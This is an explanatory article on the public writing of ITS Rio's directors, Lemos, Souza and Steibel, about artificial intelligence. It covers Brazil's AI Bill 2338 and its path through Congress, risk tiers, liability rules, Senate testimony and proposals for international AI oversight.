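# Ronaldo Lemos, Carlos Affonso Souza and Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio: their public writing on artificial intelligence

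## The three authors, their institute and Brazil's AI bill

Ronaldo Lemos, Carlos Affonso Souza and Fabro Steibel lead the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a non-profit that studies how law and public policy should deal with digital technology. All three write and speak publicly about artificial intelligence, mostly for Brazilian audiences. The legislative background to that work is Projeto de Lei 2338/2023 (Bill 2338), a general AI bill that the Brazilian Senate passed in December 2024. It is still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

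### ITS Rio

Lemos, Souza and other lawyers who had worked together at the Rio law school of the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV) founded ITS Rio in 2013. *ITS*, a short profile by Columbia Global Centers, Columbia University's network of overseas offices, describes the institute as an independent think tank that studies the social, legal, cultural and political effects of information technology and tries to shape public policy and private practice. The Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies and civil-society groups agree on standards for privacy and free expression, has admitted ITS Rio as a civil-society member. According to the initiative's announcement, the institute aims to strengthen the voice of Brazil, Latin America and the Global South in debates on regulating technology. ITS Rio therefore does advocacy as well as research, and its directors' work includes giving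 opinions on pending laws.

Teaching is a large part of ITS Rio's work. Its website offers short courses, a postgraduate specialisation in digital law and a Global Policy Fellowship, as well as reports on competition, climate action and a possible "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil".

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS)*, an entry in a third-party directory, lists grants of $575,000 in 2017 and $900,000 in 2019 from Luminate, the foundation set up by eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Those figures are old and do not come from the institute's accounts. They do not show what share of the budget Luminate covered, or whether any technology company pays for the institute's current work on AI. A reader weighing its directors' views on rules for such companies would want to know both.

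### The three directors

Lemos is a lawyer with a master's degree from Harvard Law School and a doctorate from the University of São Paulo. He writes mainly in a weekly column for *Folha de S.Paulo*, one of Brazil's largest newspapers, so most of his arguments on AI are short and written for non-lawyers. He has also presented them as a witness in the Senate. In 2020 he became one of the first members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to keep or remove users' posts.

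Souza is the academic lawyer of the three. He has a doctorate in civil law from the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ), where he now teaches. The World Economic Forum's profile of him also lists a visiting post at the University of Ottawa and an affiliation with Yale Law School's Information Society Project. He sits on the executive committee of a network of more than 100 internet research centres, with projects on AI and inclusion. RioMarket's *Carlos Affonso Souza*, a speaker's biography, gives his subjects as civil law and digital law, and mentions a column for the news portal UOL and a partnership in the law firm Rennó Penteado Sampaio. The partnership is relevant because law firms represent people who may have to pay under liability rules, though it doesn't show whether or how this interest affects his views.

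Steibel, the institute's executive director, has a background in communication research and a doctorate from the University of Leeds. He studies open government, in which citizens can see public information, take part in decisions and hold the government to account. For example, a city might publish its bus contracts online, take residents' comments before the next tender, and then have to explain why it chose the winning company. Steibel has assessed Brazil's open government commitments for the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments make such commitments.

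### The Marco Civil and its consultation

Lemos judges how Congress has handled AI by comparing it with how Brazil made the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out the rights and duties of internet users, companies and the state. He had himself called for such a law in 2007, when Congress was debating a cybercrime bill that critics feared would turn ordinary online behaviour into an offence. He argued in *Folha* that Brazil should first write a civil framework (a *marco civil*) and leave criminal penalties for later.

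The Ministry of Justice took up the idea in 2009, with the FGV research centre where Lemos and Souza then worked, and ran the drafting as an online consultation in two rounds. In the first, the ministry posted a discussion paper on principles such as privacy, free expression and net neutrality, and anyone could comment on each paragraph. The ministry used those comments to write a draft bill, which it posted in 2010 for comment article by article, before the bill went to Congress. The two rounds drew about two thousand contributions.

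The government sent the Marco Civil bill to Congress in 2011, but it stalled there until Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance, some of it aimed at Brazil, gave the government a reason to push for it. Congress changed parts of the draft before passing it in April 2014. One of the law's central rules made platforms liable for a user's post only if they ignored a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held that rule partly unconstitutional and widened the platforms' duties. The Marco Civil is therefore a better model for gathering opinions than for writing a durable law, and Lemos's complaint about the AI bill is also largely about method.

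### From Bill 21/2020 to Bill 2338

Congress began with a much lighter text, Bill 21/2020, which started in the Chamber of Deputies and passed there in September 2021. Its official title, given in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA, em 18 de junho de 2024* (2024), a Senate committee agenda, refers to "foundations, principles and guidelines" for developing and applying AI. The bill named values that AI systems should respect, including non-discrimination and transparency, and left most of the detail to each sector's regulators. It did not set stricter duties for more dangerous uses.

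The Senate did not want to pass it in that form. In 2022 its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed the Commission of Jurists, eighteen legal specialists under a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, to prepare a replacement. Lemos, Souza and Steibel were not members. The commission held hearings and took written submissions, and it approved its report on 1 December 2022. That meeting lasted 48 minutes, according to the official record (Senado Federal, 2022). But unlike with the Marco Civil, a small group of experts wrote the text first, and most of the wider public debate came after Pacheco introduced it as Bill 2338 in May 2023. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), the bill as he filed it, opens with the aims of protecting fundamental rights and securing safe and reliable systems.

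Later in 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI (CTIA, its Portuguese initials). At the committee's decisive meeting, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the chair read out its task, which was to examine the bills related to the jurists' report. The committee therefore considered Bill 2338 and the older Bill 21/2020 together. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the rapporteur, the member who writes the report and proposes the final wording.

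According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official log of the bill's progress, Gomes read a revised version on 4 July 2024 and the committee postponed its decision five days later. On 4 September the committee held its last hearing before the vote, on self-regulation and good practice, where Lemos spoke as a director of ITS Rio. The panel leaned towards business. The other speakers were a lawyer who teaches data law, a representative of the National Confederation of Industry and two people from Washington policy organisations, one of which is a trade association of technology companies.

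Senators filed almost 200 amendments in committee. A Senado Federal opinion on the last of them describes one proposal to remove copyright from the bill, another to delete the guidelines protecting workers, and three to stop the bill from classing internet applications as high-risk AI. The committee rejected the proposal on worker guidelines and accepted the others at least in part. Copyright stayed in the bill, but social network algorithms were removed from the high-risk list. The committee approved the result on 5 December 2024 and the full Senate followed on 10 December, with four senators recording their opposition. The same decision shelved Bill 21/2020 and six other AI bills. Because the Senate passed a consolidated substitute, an argument made in 2023 about "Bill 2338" may concern wording that is no longer in the bill.

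The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. In April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, signed Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025), which set up a special committee to report on it. The committee's work plan, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), names Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Canziani had been the Chamber's rapporteur for the lighter Bill 21/2020. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation, counted twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025.

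The timetable then slipped. In early June 2026 Motta was aiming for a committee vote by 9 June and a vote of the whole Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Ribeiro had not finished his text, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies meanwhile had no general AI law to follow but faced strict rules from the electoral court for the 2026 campaign.

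On 5 November 2026, eleven days after the presidential runoff, Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, still described the bill as a proposal before the Chamber. Motta wants a deal with the Senate for a constitutional reason. If the deputies amend the bill, it returns to the senators, who decide whether to keep the changes before it goes to the president for signature or veto. Bill 2338 is not law, and any version that becomes law will probably differ slightly from the one the Senate passed.

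### How the bill sorts uses of AI

Bill 2338 takes a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could do. Its definition of an AI system is broad. According to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a summary for deputies, the term means a machine-based system that works out from data how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence its surroundings. This covers both spam filters and large language models, so the bill has to distinguish between systems mainly by risk.

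The lowest tier covers low-risk uses. The bill does not list them, but Brasil de Fato (2024), a news outlet that covered the Senate vote, suggests they probably include translators, virtual assistants and customer-service systems. These uses must follow general rules on data protection and fundamental rights, with few other requirements.

High-risk uses carry heavier duties. The same report's examples include autonomous vehicles, water and electricity supply, health, education, policing, and the selection of candidates for public jobs or university places. Whoever is responsible for such a system must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a written study of whom the system could harm, how badly, and what would reduce the harm. A university that used software to rank applicants, for instance, would have to ask whether the ranking disadvantages pupils from some schools for reasons unrelated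 to their ability.

The bill prohibits uses of "excessive risk", its highest risk category. These include autonomous weapons, subliminal techniques for influencing behaviour, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to lead them into harmful acts. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), an alliance of digital-rights groups, reads the bill as allowing prohibitions to be added to this list but not removed. The coalition also wanted article 12 changed because it was concerned that small developers would build high-risk systems and then sell themselves to large groups, which would avoid the duties they would otherwise have had.

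The risk level depends on how a technology is used. In Brasil de Fato's example, facial recognition that unlocks a phone for its owner is low-risk, while the same technique used for mass surveillance in public places is high-risk. The bill goes further with real-time facial recognition in public spaces, prohibiting it except in specific situations, and the effect of that ban will depend largely on how broadly the authorities interpret the exceptions. Regulators can also change the levels as they reassess them. The National Data Protection Authority would supervise the system, working with other state bodies, self-regulatory organisations and outside experts.

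In the 2023 version, the level of risk also determined how an injured person could get compensation. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof that the defendant was at fault. If a defective pressure cooker explodes, for example, Brazilian consumer law makes the manufacturer pay for the burns even if it was careful. Under fault-based liability, the defendant has to pay only if negligence or intent is proved or presumed, as when a driver looking at a phone runs into a cyclist. If the law presumes fault, the driver has to prove that he was careful, and the cyclist doesn't have to prove negligence.

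According to a summary by the law firm BMA, the 2023 text made suppliers and operators of high-risk and excessive-risk systems strictly liable, and reversed the burden of proof for all other systems. A patient harmed by a high-risk diagnostic system would not have had to prove that anyone had been careless. If the system was low-risk, the company would have had to prove that it had not been careless to avoid paying. The Senate rewrote these articles before it passed the bill.

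## Ronaldo Lemos on Brazil's AI bill and international oversight

On 4 September 2024 Lemos testified on Bill 2338 to the Senate AI committee for ten minutes by video link. Senator Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, had invited him. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *22ª* (2024), Pontes opened the hearing by arguing for a short law that would not hold back AI in Brazil and would leave subjects such as copyright and elections to existing laws and agencies. All five speakers wanted changes to the draft and none defended it, so nobody challenged Lemos's claims that day. Christina Dias of the National Confederation of Industry, who spoke last, said her organisation agreed with everything she had heard.

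Lemos wanted a different bill, which he described as original, Brazilian and equal to the country's abilities. He did not ask the senators to drop the existing one.

### How the Senate consulted the public

Lemos told the senators that far fewer people had taken part in making the AI bill than in making the Marco Civil. Most Brazilians, including many who work in technology, did not know that an AI law was close to a vote. He asked for more chances to comment, including some for particular industries.

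Pontes had said at the start that the committee had already held more than ten public hearings. Both men could be right, because a hearing gathers much less public input than an open consultation like the Marco Civil's. At this hearing, five invited speakers had ten minutes each. The acting chair then read out nine questions sent in by the public and offered the speakers two minutes each to comment.

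ITS Rio had asked for wider participation four months earlier. Its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), finished two weeks after the rapporteur released a new draft, explained that the short deadline had forced the institute to leave out many issues.

Lemos also complained that the Senate had not published the replies to its written consultation until someone filed a request under Brazil's freedom-of-information law. He did not say who filed it or how long the Senate took to answer. If the replies stay private, outsiders can't check whether the drafters dealt with the objections in them, or whether a few organisations supplied much of the wording, even if the Senate holds more hearings.

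### Whether the bill copies the EU law

Lemos's main complaint about the bill's content was that it copied the framework of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that sets duties according to risk. He thought the AI Act was well made, but for a much richer region with many member states. He cited Gabriele Mazzini, who helped write it and who told newspapers on a visit to Brazil that the country should not copy it. Lemos added that Brazil had left out the part of the European approach that promotes industry, including investment and agencies to oversee it.

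Luis Fernando Prado, a data lawyer at the same hearing, thought the Brazilian draft had also left out the EU's exceptions while adopting its obligations. The AI Act largely exempts systems still in testing, for instance, and has an exception for open-source systems. Prado said the Brazilian draft had neither, which made it stricter than the European law on those points.

Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) gave the most developed reply ten months later, in the *Folha* article *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*. They do not name Lemos, but they reject his claim. They argue that the Senate's text is "by no means" a copy, because it went through four substitute versions after public hearings and ended up with a different design. The European law is more than 200 pages long and relies on central supervisors. The Brazilian text is less prescriptive and leaves most enforcement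 to agencies that already regulate particular sectors, with the data protection authority coordinating them. The three also stress that a system that controls irrigation on a farm would need no algorithmic impact assessment, while one that decides who receives social assistance would face much heavier requirements.

Two of the three were defending their own work, since Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur of the Commission of Jurists and Bruno Bioni was a member. They were also describing the December 2024 text, whereas Lemos had criticised a draft from before the last rounds of negotiation.

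Still, their point about enforcement is good. The health regulator, which already knows hospitals, would have the main responsibility for overseeing a hospital's software, and that is a real difference in design. They are less convincing when they say that Brazil regulates after the event and Europe beforehand. The Brazilian bill requires an impact assessment, which is useful mainly before a system goes into service. The bill's risk tiers also look European, and it has special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term the AI Act uses too. "Copy" is too strong a word for the whole bill, but it fairly describes how the bill sorts AI systems.

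Lemos's point about industrial policy has a different weakness. The AI Act contains some help for small companies and supervised testing, but most EU money for AI comes through separate programmes such as Horizon Europe. Brazil had not forgotten industrial policy, because it too had a separate programme, the Brazilian AI Plan, which the federal government had presented five weeks before he spoke. Whether the plan and the bill fit together is a harder question.

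### Risk, work and competition

Lemos said that a Brazilian AI law should have three pillars. The first was risk, which he thought the bill already covered. Risk took up almost all of the bill, and he compared it to a football team made up only of defenders. The second pillar was work, meaning training for workers, higher productivity and preparation for the jobs that AI will change. The third combined competition, which meant preventing AI from concentrating economic power on a scale not seen before, with competitiveness, which meant helping Brazilian industry and agriculture to sell AI abroad and use it well at home.

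The comparison exaggerates a little. Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), the bill as Pacheco filed it, already named innovation, free competition and respect for labour rights among its foundations. But such foundations mostly guide how judges and regulators read the rest of the law. They do not fund courses or break up monopolies, and Lemos was asking for policies.

The bill's defenders partly agree with Lemos about what it lacks, but less so about where it came from. Bioni and colleagues end by asking the Chamber of Deputies to strengthen the role of Cade (Brazil's competition authority), fund digital literacy, support research and open AI systems, and require periodic reviews of the Brazilian AI Plan. Most of these improvements would fit under Lemos's pillars of work and competition.

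Lemos's warning about concentrated economic power drew less interest at the hearing. Dias, who spoke directly after him, welcomed the idea of promoting innovation but did not address the warning.

Lemos thought Brazil already had a rule for one harm, sexual deepfakes. When a member of the public asked about them, he replied that the Marco Civil covers sexual images shared without consent. That rule makes a platform liable if it leaves such an image up after the victim has notified it. This gives the victim a way to get the image removed, but the rule puts no duty on the company whose software made the image.

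### Health and the Brazilian AI Plan

The Brazilian AI Plan budgets about R$23 billion for 2024 to 2028. More than half is for innovation in companies. The rest goes mainly to computing infrastructure, public services and training, with a small amount for work on regulation. Lemos praised the plan as forward-looking but said that it and the bill seemed to come from different countries. He gave the example of health care, where the plan promotes AI, while the bill treats health as a high-risk field and puts what he called an "absolutely excessive" regulatory weight on it.

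Suppose a company builds software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The plan might help pay for it, because public hospitals are short of radiologists. The bill would require the company to carry out an impact assessment, which might find that the software misses more cases in patients whose X-rays come from older machines. A government can consistently fund the software and require that check, just as governments pay for vaccine research and also require clinical trials. The two policies would conflict only if the checks cost so much that hospitals or small companies gave up on useful systems. Lemos gave no figures for the cost.

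He also said that all health applications, "or a good part" of them, would count as high-risk. Courtney Lang, who spoke for a technology companies' association, told the same hearing that article 14 of the draft already exempted systems that do not decide the outcome. On her reading, software that reminds patients of appointments would probably be exempt from the heavier duties, while software that decides who gets a hospital bed would not. The X-ray program falls between the two if a doctor reviews every image, and a regulator would have to decide how much that review counts.

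Lemos's point about the order of events is stronger. He thinks Brazil should have written the plan first and based the law on it, so that senators knew which uses the country wanted before they set the rules. Instead, the plan followed the jurists' draft by about a year and a half.

### Clean energy and joint purchasing

Lemos wanted the bill to treat Brazil's electricity as an asset for the AI industry. He told the senators that Brazil was the only country with 93.1% clean energy, and that data centres would use 4.5% of the planet's energy in the coming years. He argued that Brazil could therefore "get rich" by supplying power to AI data centres and selling renewable energy certificates abroad. A certificate records that a generator has produced one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and the generator can sell the certificate separately from the power. The buyer then counts that clean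 megawatt-hour as its own, and whoever used the electricity in Brazil can no longer do so.

His first figure covers only electricity. According to the federal energy planning agency, EPE, renewables supplied about 89% of Brazil's electricity in 2023 but only about 49% of its total energy, because lorries, aircraft and much of industry burn fossil fuels. Counts that cover only the national grid are a few points higher, which may explain the 93.1%. Norway, Iceland and Paraguay also get nearly all their electricity from renewable sources, though their economies are far smaller.

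The 4.5% figure looks high. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected a little under 3% for 2030. Their share of all energy is several times smaller, since electricity meets only about a fifth of the world's final energy demand. His argument can still hold after these corrections, because data centres run on electricity and Brazil's is unusually clean for a large economy.

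A bigger difficulty is that new data centres need additional power, and the present mix does not show where it will come from. Congress has since addressed the subject in PL 278/2026, a tax bill for data centres separate from Bill 2338. According to BMA, the text sent to the president for signature requires supply from "renewable or low-emission" sources and leaves the details to later regulation. The firm also cites official projections that data centres will need 5.6 gigawatts by 2030 and 20 gigawatts within ten years. For comparison, da Guia (2026) reports in *A confusão entre a tecnologia e um modelo de negócios* that the Ministry of Communications celebrated reaching one gigawatt of contracted power on 25 November 2026.

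Brazil could also supply electricity for data centres and gain little in return. Bioni and colleagues make this objection to a Goiás state law meant to attract data centres, which doesn't clearly reserve any computing capacity for Brazilian companies or universities. Lemos did not propose reserving capacity in his testimony, although it would have suited his pillar on competitiveness.

His proposal for joint purchasing does address computing capacity. He said Brazil was developing AI alone and should join other countries in buying what it needs to train models, as it already does with vaccines. The Pan American Health Organization has pooled Latin American governments' vaccine orders since the late 1970s, which lowers the price. Joint purchasing would probably help less with advanced chips, because only a few companies make them and the United States restricts who may buy them. A group of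 countries could negotiate a discount and still need US permission.

### What the Senate changed after he spoke

Few of Lemos's requests appear in the text that the committee approved three months later. The clearest match is on training. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) records that the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, partly accepted an amendment by Senator Fabiano Contarato that added continuing training programmes to the bill's guidelines on work. Nothing in the record links the amendment to Lemos. Gomes explained that the provisions on work only give direction to public policy and leave the government to develop it, so the guideline creates no programme by itself.

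The committee was more cautious about data centres than Lemos was. It rejected an amendment to create free-trade zones for them, because tax-free imports might hurt Brazilian equipment makers. Lemos had not asked for such zones, but of the proposals the committee decided on that day, this was the closest to his own. Gomes's list of the main changes to the bill includes nothing on joint purchasing, renewable energy certificates or the Brazilian AI Plan. Brasil de Fato reported that health was still among the high-risk fields when the full Senate voted.

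The committee's text may differ in places from the one the Senate passed on 10 December. The Senate recorded 45 more amendments for the floor vote, 14 of which their author withdrew.

The larger changes that autumn went the way industry wanted. In early December Brasil de Fato still described the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta as opponents of the bill. An article in Brasil de Fato complained that the version Gomes read out on 28 November had loosened companies' duties considerably and allowed more cases to qualify for simplified rules. The preliminary risk assessment, which Prado and Dias had both criticised in September, went from an obligation to a recommended practice. On 5 December Gomes thanked the confederation for indicating its "convergence" with the text. Lemos had asked for a law that did more for workers, competition and industry, but the Senate mostly reduced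 companies' obligations.

The committee also added a ban on AI systems whose purpose is to produce or spread material depicting the sexual abuse of children. The ban is relevant to Lemos's answer about deepfakes because it applies to the people who make such software, whom the Marco Civil's removal rule does not cover.

### An atomic agency for AI

Three months before the hearing, Lemos (2024) discussed in his *Folha* column whether AI needs an international body like the one for nuclear energy. He had just attended a Stanford University working group on the question with the main AI companies, members of the US government and officials from countries including India.

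His comparison starts in 1953, when the United States led in nuclear technology and the Soviet Union was its only rival. President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, which offered allies help with civilian nuclear power if they accepted rules and limits. Atoms for Peace led to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Pakistan and Israel built their first reactors through the programme, and the Soviet Union began to supply its own allies. The technology spread so fast that both powers became alarmed. In the middle of the Cold War, they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to contain it.

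Lemos saw the United States and China in a similar position, with about 80% of AI infrastructure between them. The Stanford group discussed whether Washington should offer developing countries access to AI in exchange for promises of safe and peaceful use. It also discussed restricting exports of the most advanced models and chips.

The history he tells shows a risk in that bargain, because help with peaceful uses can leave a country better able to build weapons, whatever it promised at the start. Pakistan later tested nuclear weapons, most experts believe Israel has them, and neither country signed the 1968 treaty.

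Lemos thought that an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would take a colossal effort, and that the comparison fits badly because private companies develop AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology. But private ownership does not rule out international inspection. The atomic agency's inspectors visit privately owned reactors in Japan with the government's consent. His other reason, that AI has a much wider range of uses, from autonomous weapons to telling jokes, is more serious. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium and compare the total with a country's declaration. Counting copies of a language model would be a poor measure of danger, because the same model can write a joke or help with a cyberattack. Counting advanced chips might be more practical, since the largest models need many thousands of them, but Lemos discussed chips only as something to restrict.

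He preferred an oversight council of companies, governments, scientists and the countries that chose to join, and he wanted Brazil to help design it. He did not say in the column what the council could do if a company ignored it.

Lemos had joined a body with a similar name, Meta's Oversight Board, which he described in *Facebook’s Oversight Board* (2020) as independent of the company and created to limit its power. According to the Board's *Board Member Spotlight*, he joined partly because he had grown up under a dictatorship that cut scenes from the films he loved. The same profile lists him as a partner in Rennó Penteado Sampaio, the law firm where Souza is also a partner.

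The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts because Meta agreed in advance to obey it, and Meta funds it through a trust. An AI council would need similar agreements from competing companies, some American and some Chinese. If the firms behind most of that 80% stayed out, the council could do little more than publish opinions. Lemos's June 2024 column proposes giving companies a place on the body that oversees them, but does not mention his own seat on the Oversight Board, which readers might have wanted to know about.

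Governments have so far built something weaker than either model. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of public AI safety institutes to share testing methods. Brazil was not a founding member. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on how to govern it. The dialogue has some of the breadth that Lemos wanted. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a laboratory or stop a company from releasing an AI model.

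### Whether machines understand

Lemos's earlier writing on AI was more philosophical. *Existirá uma IA de fato inteligente?* (Lemos, 2021) discusses the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In Lemos's version, someone who speaks only Portuguese sits in a locked room with a computer that can answer questions in Chinese. When notes in Chinese come under the door, the person shows them to the computer and passes its answers back. The Chinese speaker outside wrongly concludes that somebody in the room knows Chinese.

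In Searle's original, the person takes the place of the computer, following a rulebook for matching symbols by hand. The argument depends on this, because if someone can carry out every step of the program and still understand no Chinese, then running a program isn't enough for understanding. In Lemos's version the person only carries messages, so we can't infer anything about the machine from that person's ignorance. A well-known reply to Searle's own version is that the understanding might belong to the whole system of person, rulebook and room.

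Lemos applied the argument to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released the year before. He called it the most powerful autocomplete ever made, excellent at syntax (how words fit together) but unable to handle semantics (what they mean). He described the first book written with it, *Pharmako-AI*, whose human author compared the process to gardening, with the program developing her ideas and her pruning the result. But his main worry was political. He feared that if the syntax became good enough, people might stop caring about meaning and let themselves "be governed by algorithms" that cannot understand their own output.

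Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3, which makes that worry more pressing. Their greater capability does not settle the philosophical question, because Searle's argument is about understanding, and he accepted that the answers might be perfect.

By mid-2023 Lemos was writing about the same technology as a practical tool. In a book chapter, *Um guia sobre como usar a Inteligência Artificial como Santo Expedito Digital*, he admitted that he had missed his deadline and turned to language models for help, and he compared them to Saint Expeditus, to whom Brazilians pray in urgent cases. The chapter does not show that he had changed his mind about Searle, since one can use a tool without believing that it understands anything. His two *Folha* columns on AI, from April 2021 and June 2024, cannot show whether his views changed in 2025 or 2026. They are a small sample of his weekly writing,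 and both came out before the Senate passed the bill.

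## Carlos Affonso Souza on liability for harm caused by AI

Souza spoke to the Commission of Jurists in 2022 and to the Senate AI committee in 2023, but he didn't say either time whether liability for harm caused by AI should be strict or depend on fault. He came closer to the question in a 2018 article he wrote with three colleagues about giving robots legal personality. All three predate the text that the Senate passed in December 2024, so they can't show what he thinks of its liability provisions.

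### Testimony for Abranet

Souza appeared before the Senate AI committee on 26 October 2023 as a consultant to Abranet, an internet industry association. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he told the senators that he was representing the association, whose 400 or more members include payment companies, internet providers and digital platforms. Companies like these build or use AI and have an interest in light liability rules. The testimony is stronger evidence of Abranet's position than of his own.

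Souza did not discuss liability, though it was on the agenda that day. This may be because he spoke last of ten and said he would try to avoid subjects others had already covered. Adriana Rollo, who spoke just before him for an international AI association, had criticised the draft's liability rules in some detail.

His main argument was that AI is not a sector. He said a company without AI would soon seem as strange as one that isn't on the internet, so the law should treat AI as normal. He therefore disliked the bill's term "person affected by artificial intelligence systems", since AI would affect everybody several times a day. He thought the data protection law's term, "data subject", was more neutral. Marcela Mattiuzzo, from an institute that studies competition and consumer law, had already raised a more practical problem with the same part of the bill, which was that it gave affected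 people the same rights whatever the system's level of risk.

Souza's other criticism, which matters more for liability, was that the draft recognised only two kinds of company, the supplier and the operator of an AI system. He pointed out that many products now start from a foundation model such as GPT, Llama or Stable Diffusion, a large general model that other companies adapt. If a company builds a chatbot for a bank on top of Llama, for example, it is hard to tell whether Meta, which makes Llama, is also a supplier of the chatbot.

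The draft made suppliers and operators liable for harm, so a company that was neither might have escaped liability. Souza did not make this point himself or say whether the developer of a foundation model should be liable. Rollo wanted the bill to define developers separately because the draft could keep them liable after they had left the chain of distribution. The Senate later replaced the two roles with three (developer, distributor and applier), which partly gives Souza and Rollo what they wanted.

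He also asked for more coordination between Congress, the government and the courts, a request he attributed to Abranet's recent statements. In his closing remarks, he answered a question about artists' rights by describing a Japanese approach that separates training a model from releasing its output and makes a copyright exception for training. He thought the bill's copyright article needed deeper discussion.

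### Advice to the Commission of Jurists

Seventeen months earlier, Souza had spoken to the jurists who were writing the draft. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), list him under his university and ITS Rio. He spoke in the afternoon on a panel about regulatory tools for innovation and was not on the commission's liability panel that morning.

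He told the jurists that Brazil had learned from its experience with the internet that not every new technology needs a new law. He preferred to give regulators a set of tools to choose from according to the sector and the moment. One tool was the impact report, which should identify a system's benefits and risks and lead to changes in the system itself. He also warned against importing technology made for other countries, which might not run on the cheaper phones many Brazilians use or might leave a public body dependent on its supplier.

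Souza wanted the state to set an example through what it buys. The São Paulo metro needed AI to predict when its rails would need maintenance, and no ready-made product existed, so it used a type of contract that lets a public body pay for development when the result is uncertain. It also set up an independent council of experts to assess the tool. Such an assessment can find faults before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't settle who pays if the system misses a cracked rail and a train derails.

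He also praised an article of the older Bill 21/2020 that encouraged supervised testing, impact analysis and industry self-regulation. The bill also favoured fault-based liability for AI. That morning Anderson Schreiber, who teaches at the same university as Souza, had told the jurists that this preference made no sense, because Brazilian law already leans towards strict liability for unusually risky activities. Souza did not comment on that part of the bill.

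### Should robots be legal persons?

*Considerações iniciais sobre inteligência artificial, ética e autonomia pessoal* (2018), by Danilo Doneda, Laura Schertel Mendes, Souza and Norberto Andrade, discusses who should pay when a robot causes harm. Doneda and Mendes later joined the Commission of Jurists, and Andrade worked on privacy and public policy at Facebook.

In 2017 the European Parliament recommended considering a form of legal personality for autonomous robots, largely because of worries about compensation. When a robot injures somebody, the responsible party might be its manufacturer, the firm that programmed it or a third company that uses it to serve customers. If the robot were a legal person with its own money, the victim could claim against it.

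The four authors see the appeal of giving robots legal personality, since the law already gives it to foundations, which consist of assets set aside for a purpose. But they doubt that it is the best way to compensate victims. They ask who would manage the robot's money and whether a broad form of insurance would work better, though they do not say how that insurance would be designed.

Their doubt is reasonable. A robot has only the money somebody gives it, so a victim could win in court and collect nothing, while the manufacturer avoided paying. A law could require a minimum fund for each robot, but that would be a complicated way of arranging insurance.

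The article also doesn't say which of two quite different kinds of insurance the authors have in mind. For decades, Brazil's compulsory motor insurance, DPVAT, paid injured people regardless of who had caused the accident. Ordinary liability insurance pays only if the insured person is liable, which brings back the question of fault.

They also think compensation is too narrow a basis for deciding a robot's legal status. People respond to robots socially, especially to those that look human or care for the sick. France and Portugal no longer classify animals as mere things, and the four ask whether similar reasoning could apply to robots. They leave legal personality open as a serious possibility.

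Another part of the article is more useful for today's AI, most of which has no body. It describes an American businessman whose card company cut his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800 because he had used shops popular with people who had poor credit histories. To show that such a system discriminates, a customer needs to know what data it uses or how it weighs them, and the company may keep both secret. Five years before Bill 2338, Doneda and colleagues had described this problem of proof. They looked to data ethics for an answer, and possibly to legislation later, but did not propose changing the burden of proof.

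### The liability articles before and after the Senate's changes

Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, spoke on the liability panel in 2022. Her *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (2026) compares the jurists' draft with the text now before the Chamber of Deputies.

Article 27 of the draft made liability strict for high-risk and excessive-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. It required full compensation regardless of how autonomous the system was. Where liability was strict, each company had to pay in proportion to its part in the damage. Article 29 kept consumer cases under the Consumer Code.

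The Senate removed the link between risk level and type of liability. Under Article 35 of its text, the Consumer Code governs consumer cases. Under Article 36, the Civil Code and any special law govern the rest, and the judge must consider how autonomous and risky the system is and what kinds of companies are involved. The Civil Code normally requires fault, but liability is strict when an activity by its nature creates risks for other people. A judge can therefore still hold the user of a dangerous system strictly liable, but the bill no longer requires it.

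Article 37, the main addition, requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a marked disadvantage or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. Two other articles keep companies liable while they test systems under a regulator's supervision, and preserve special rules such as those on environmental damage.

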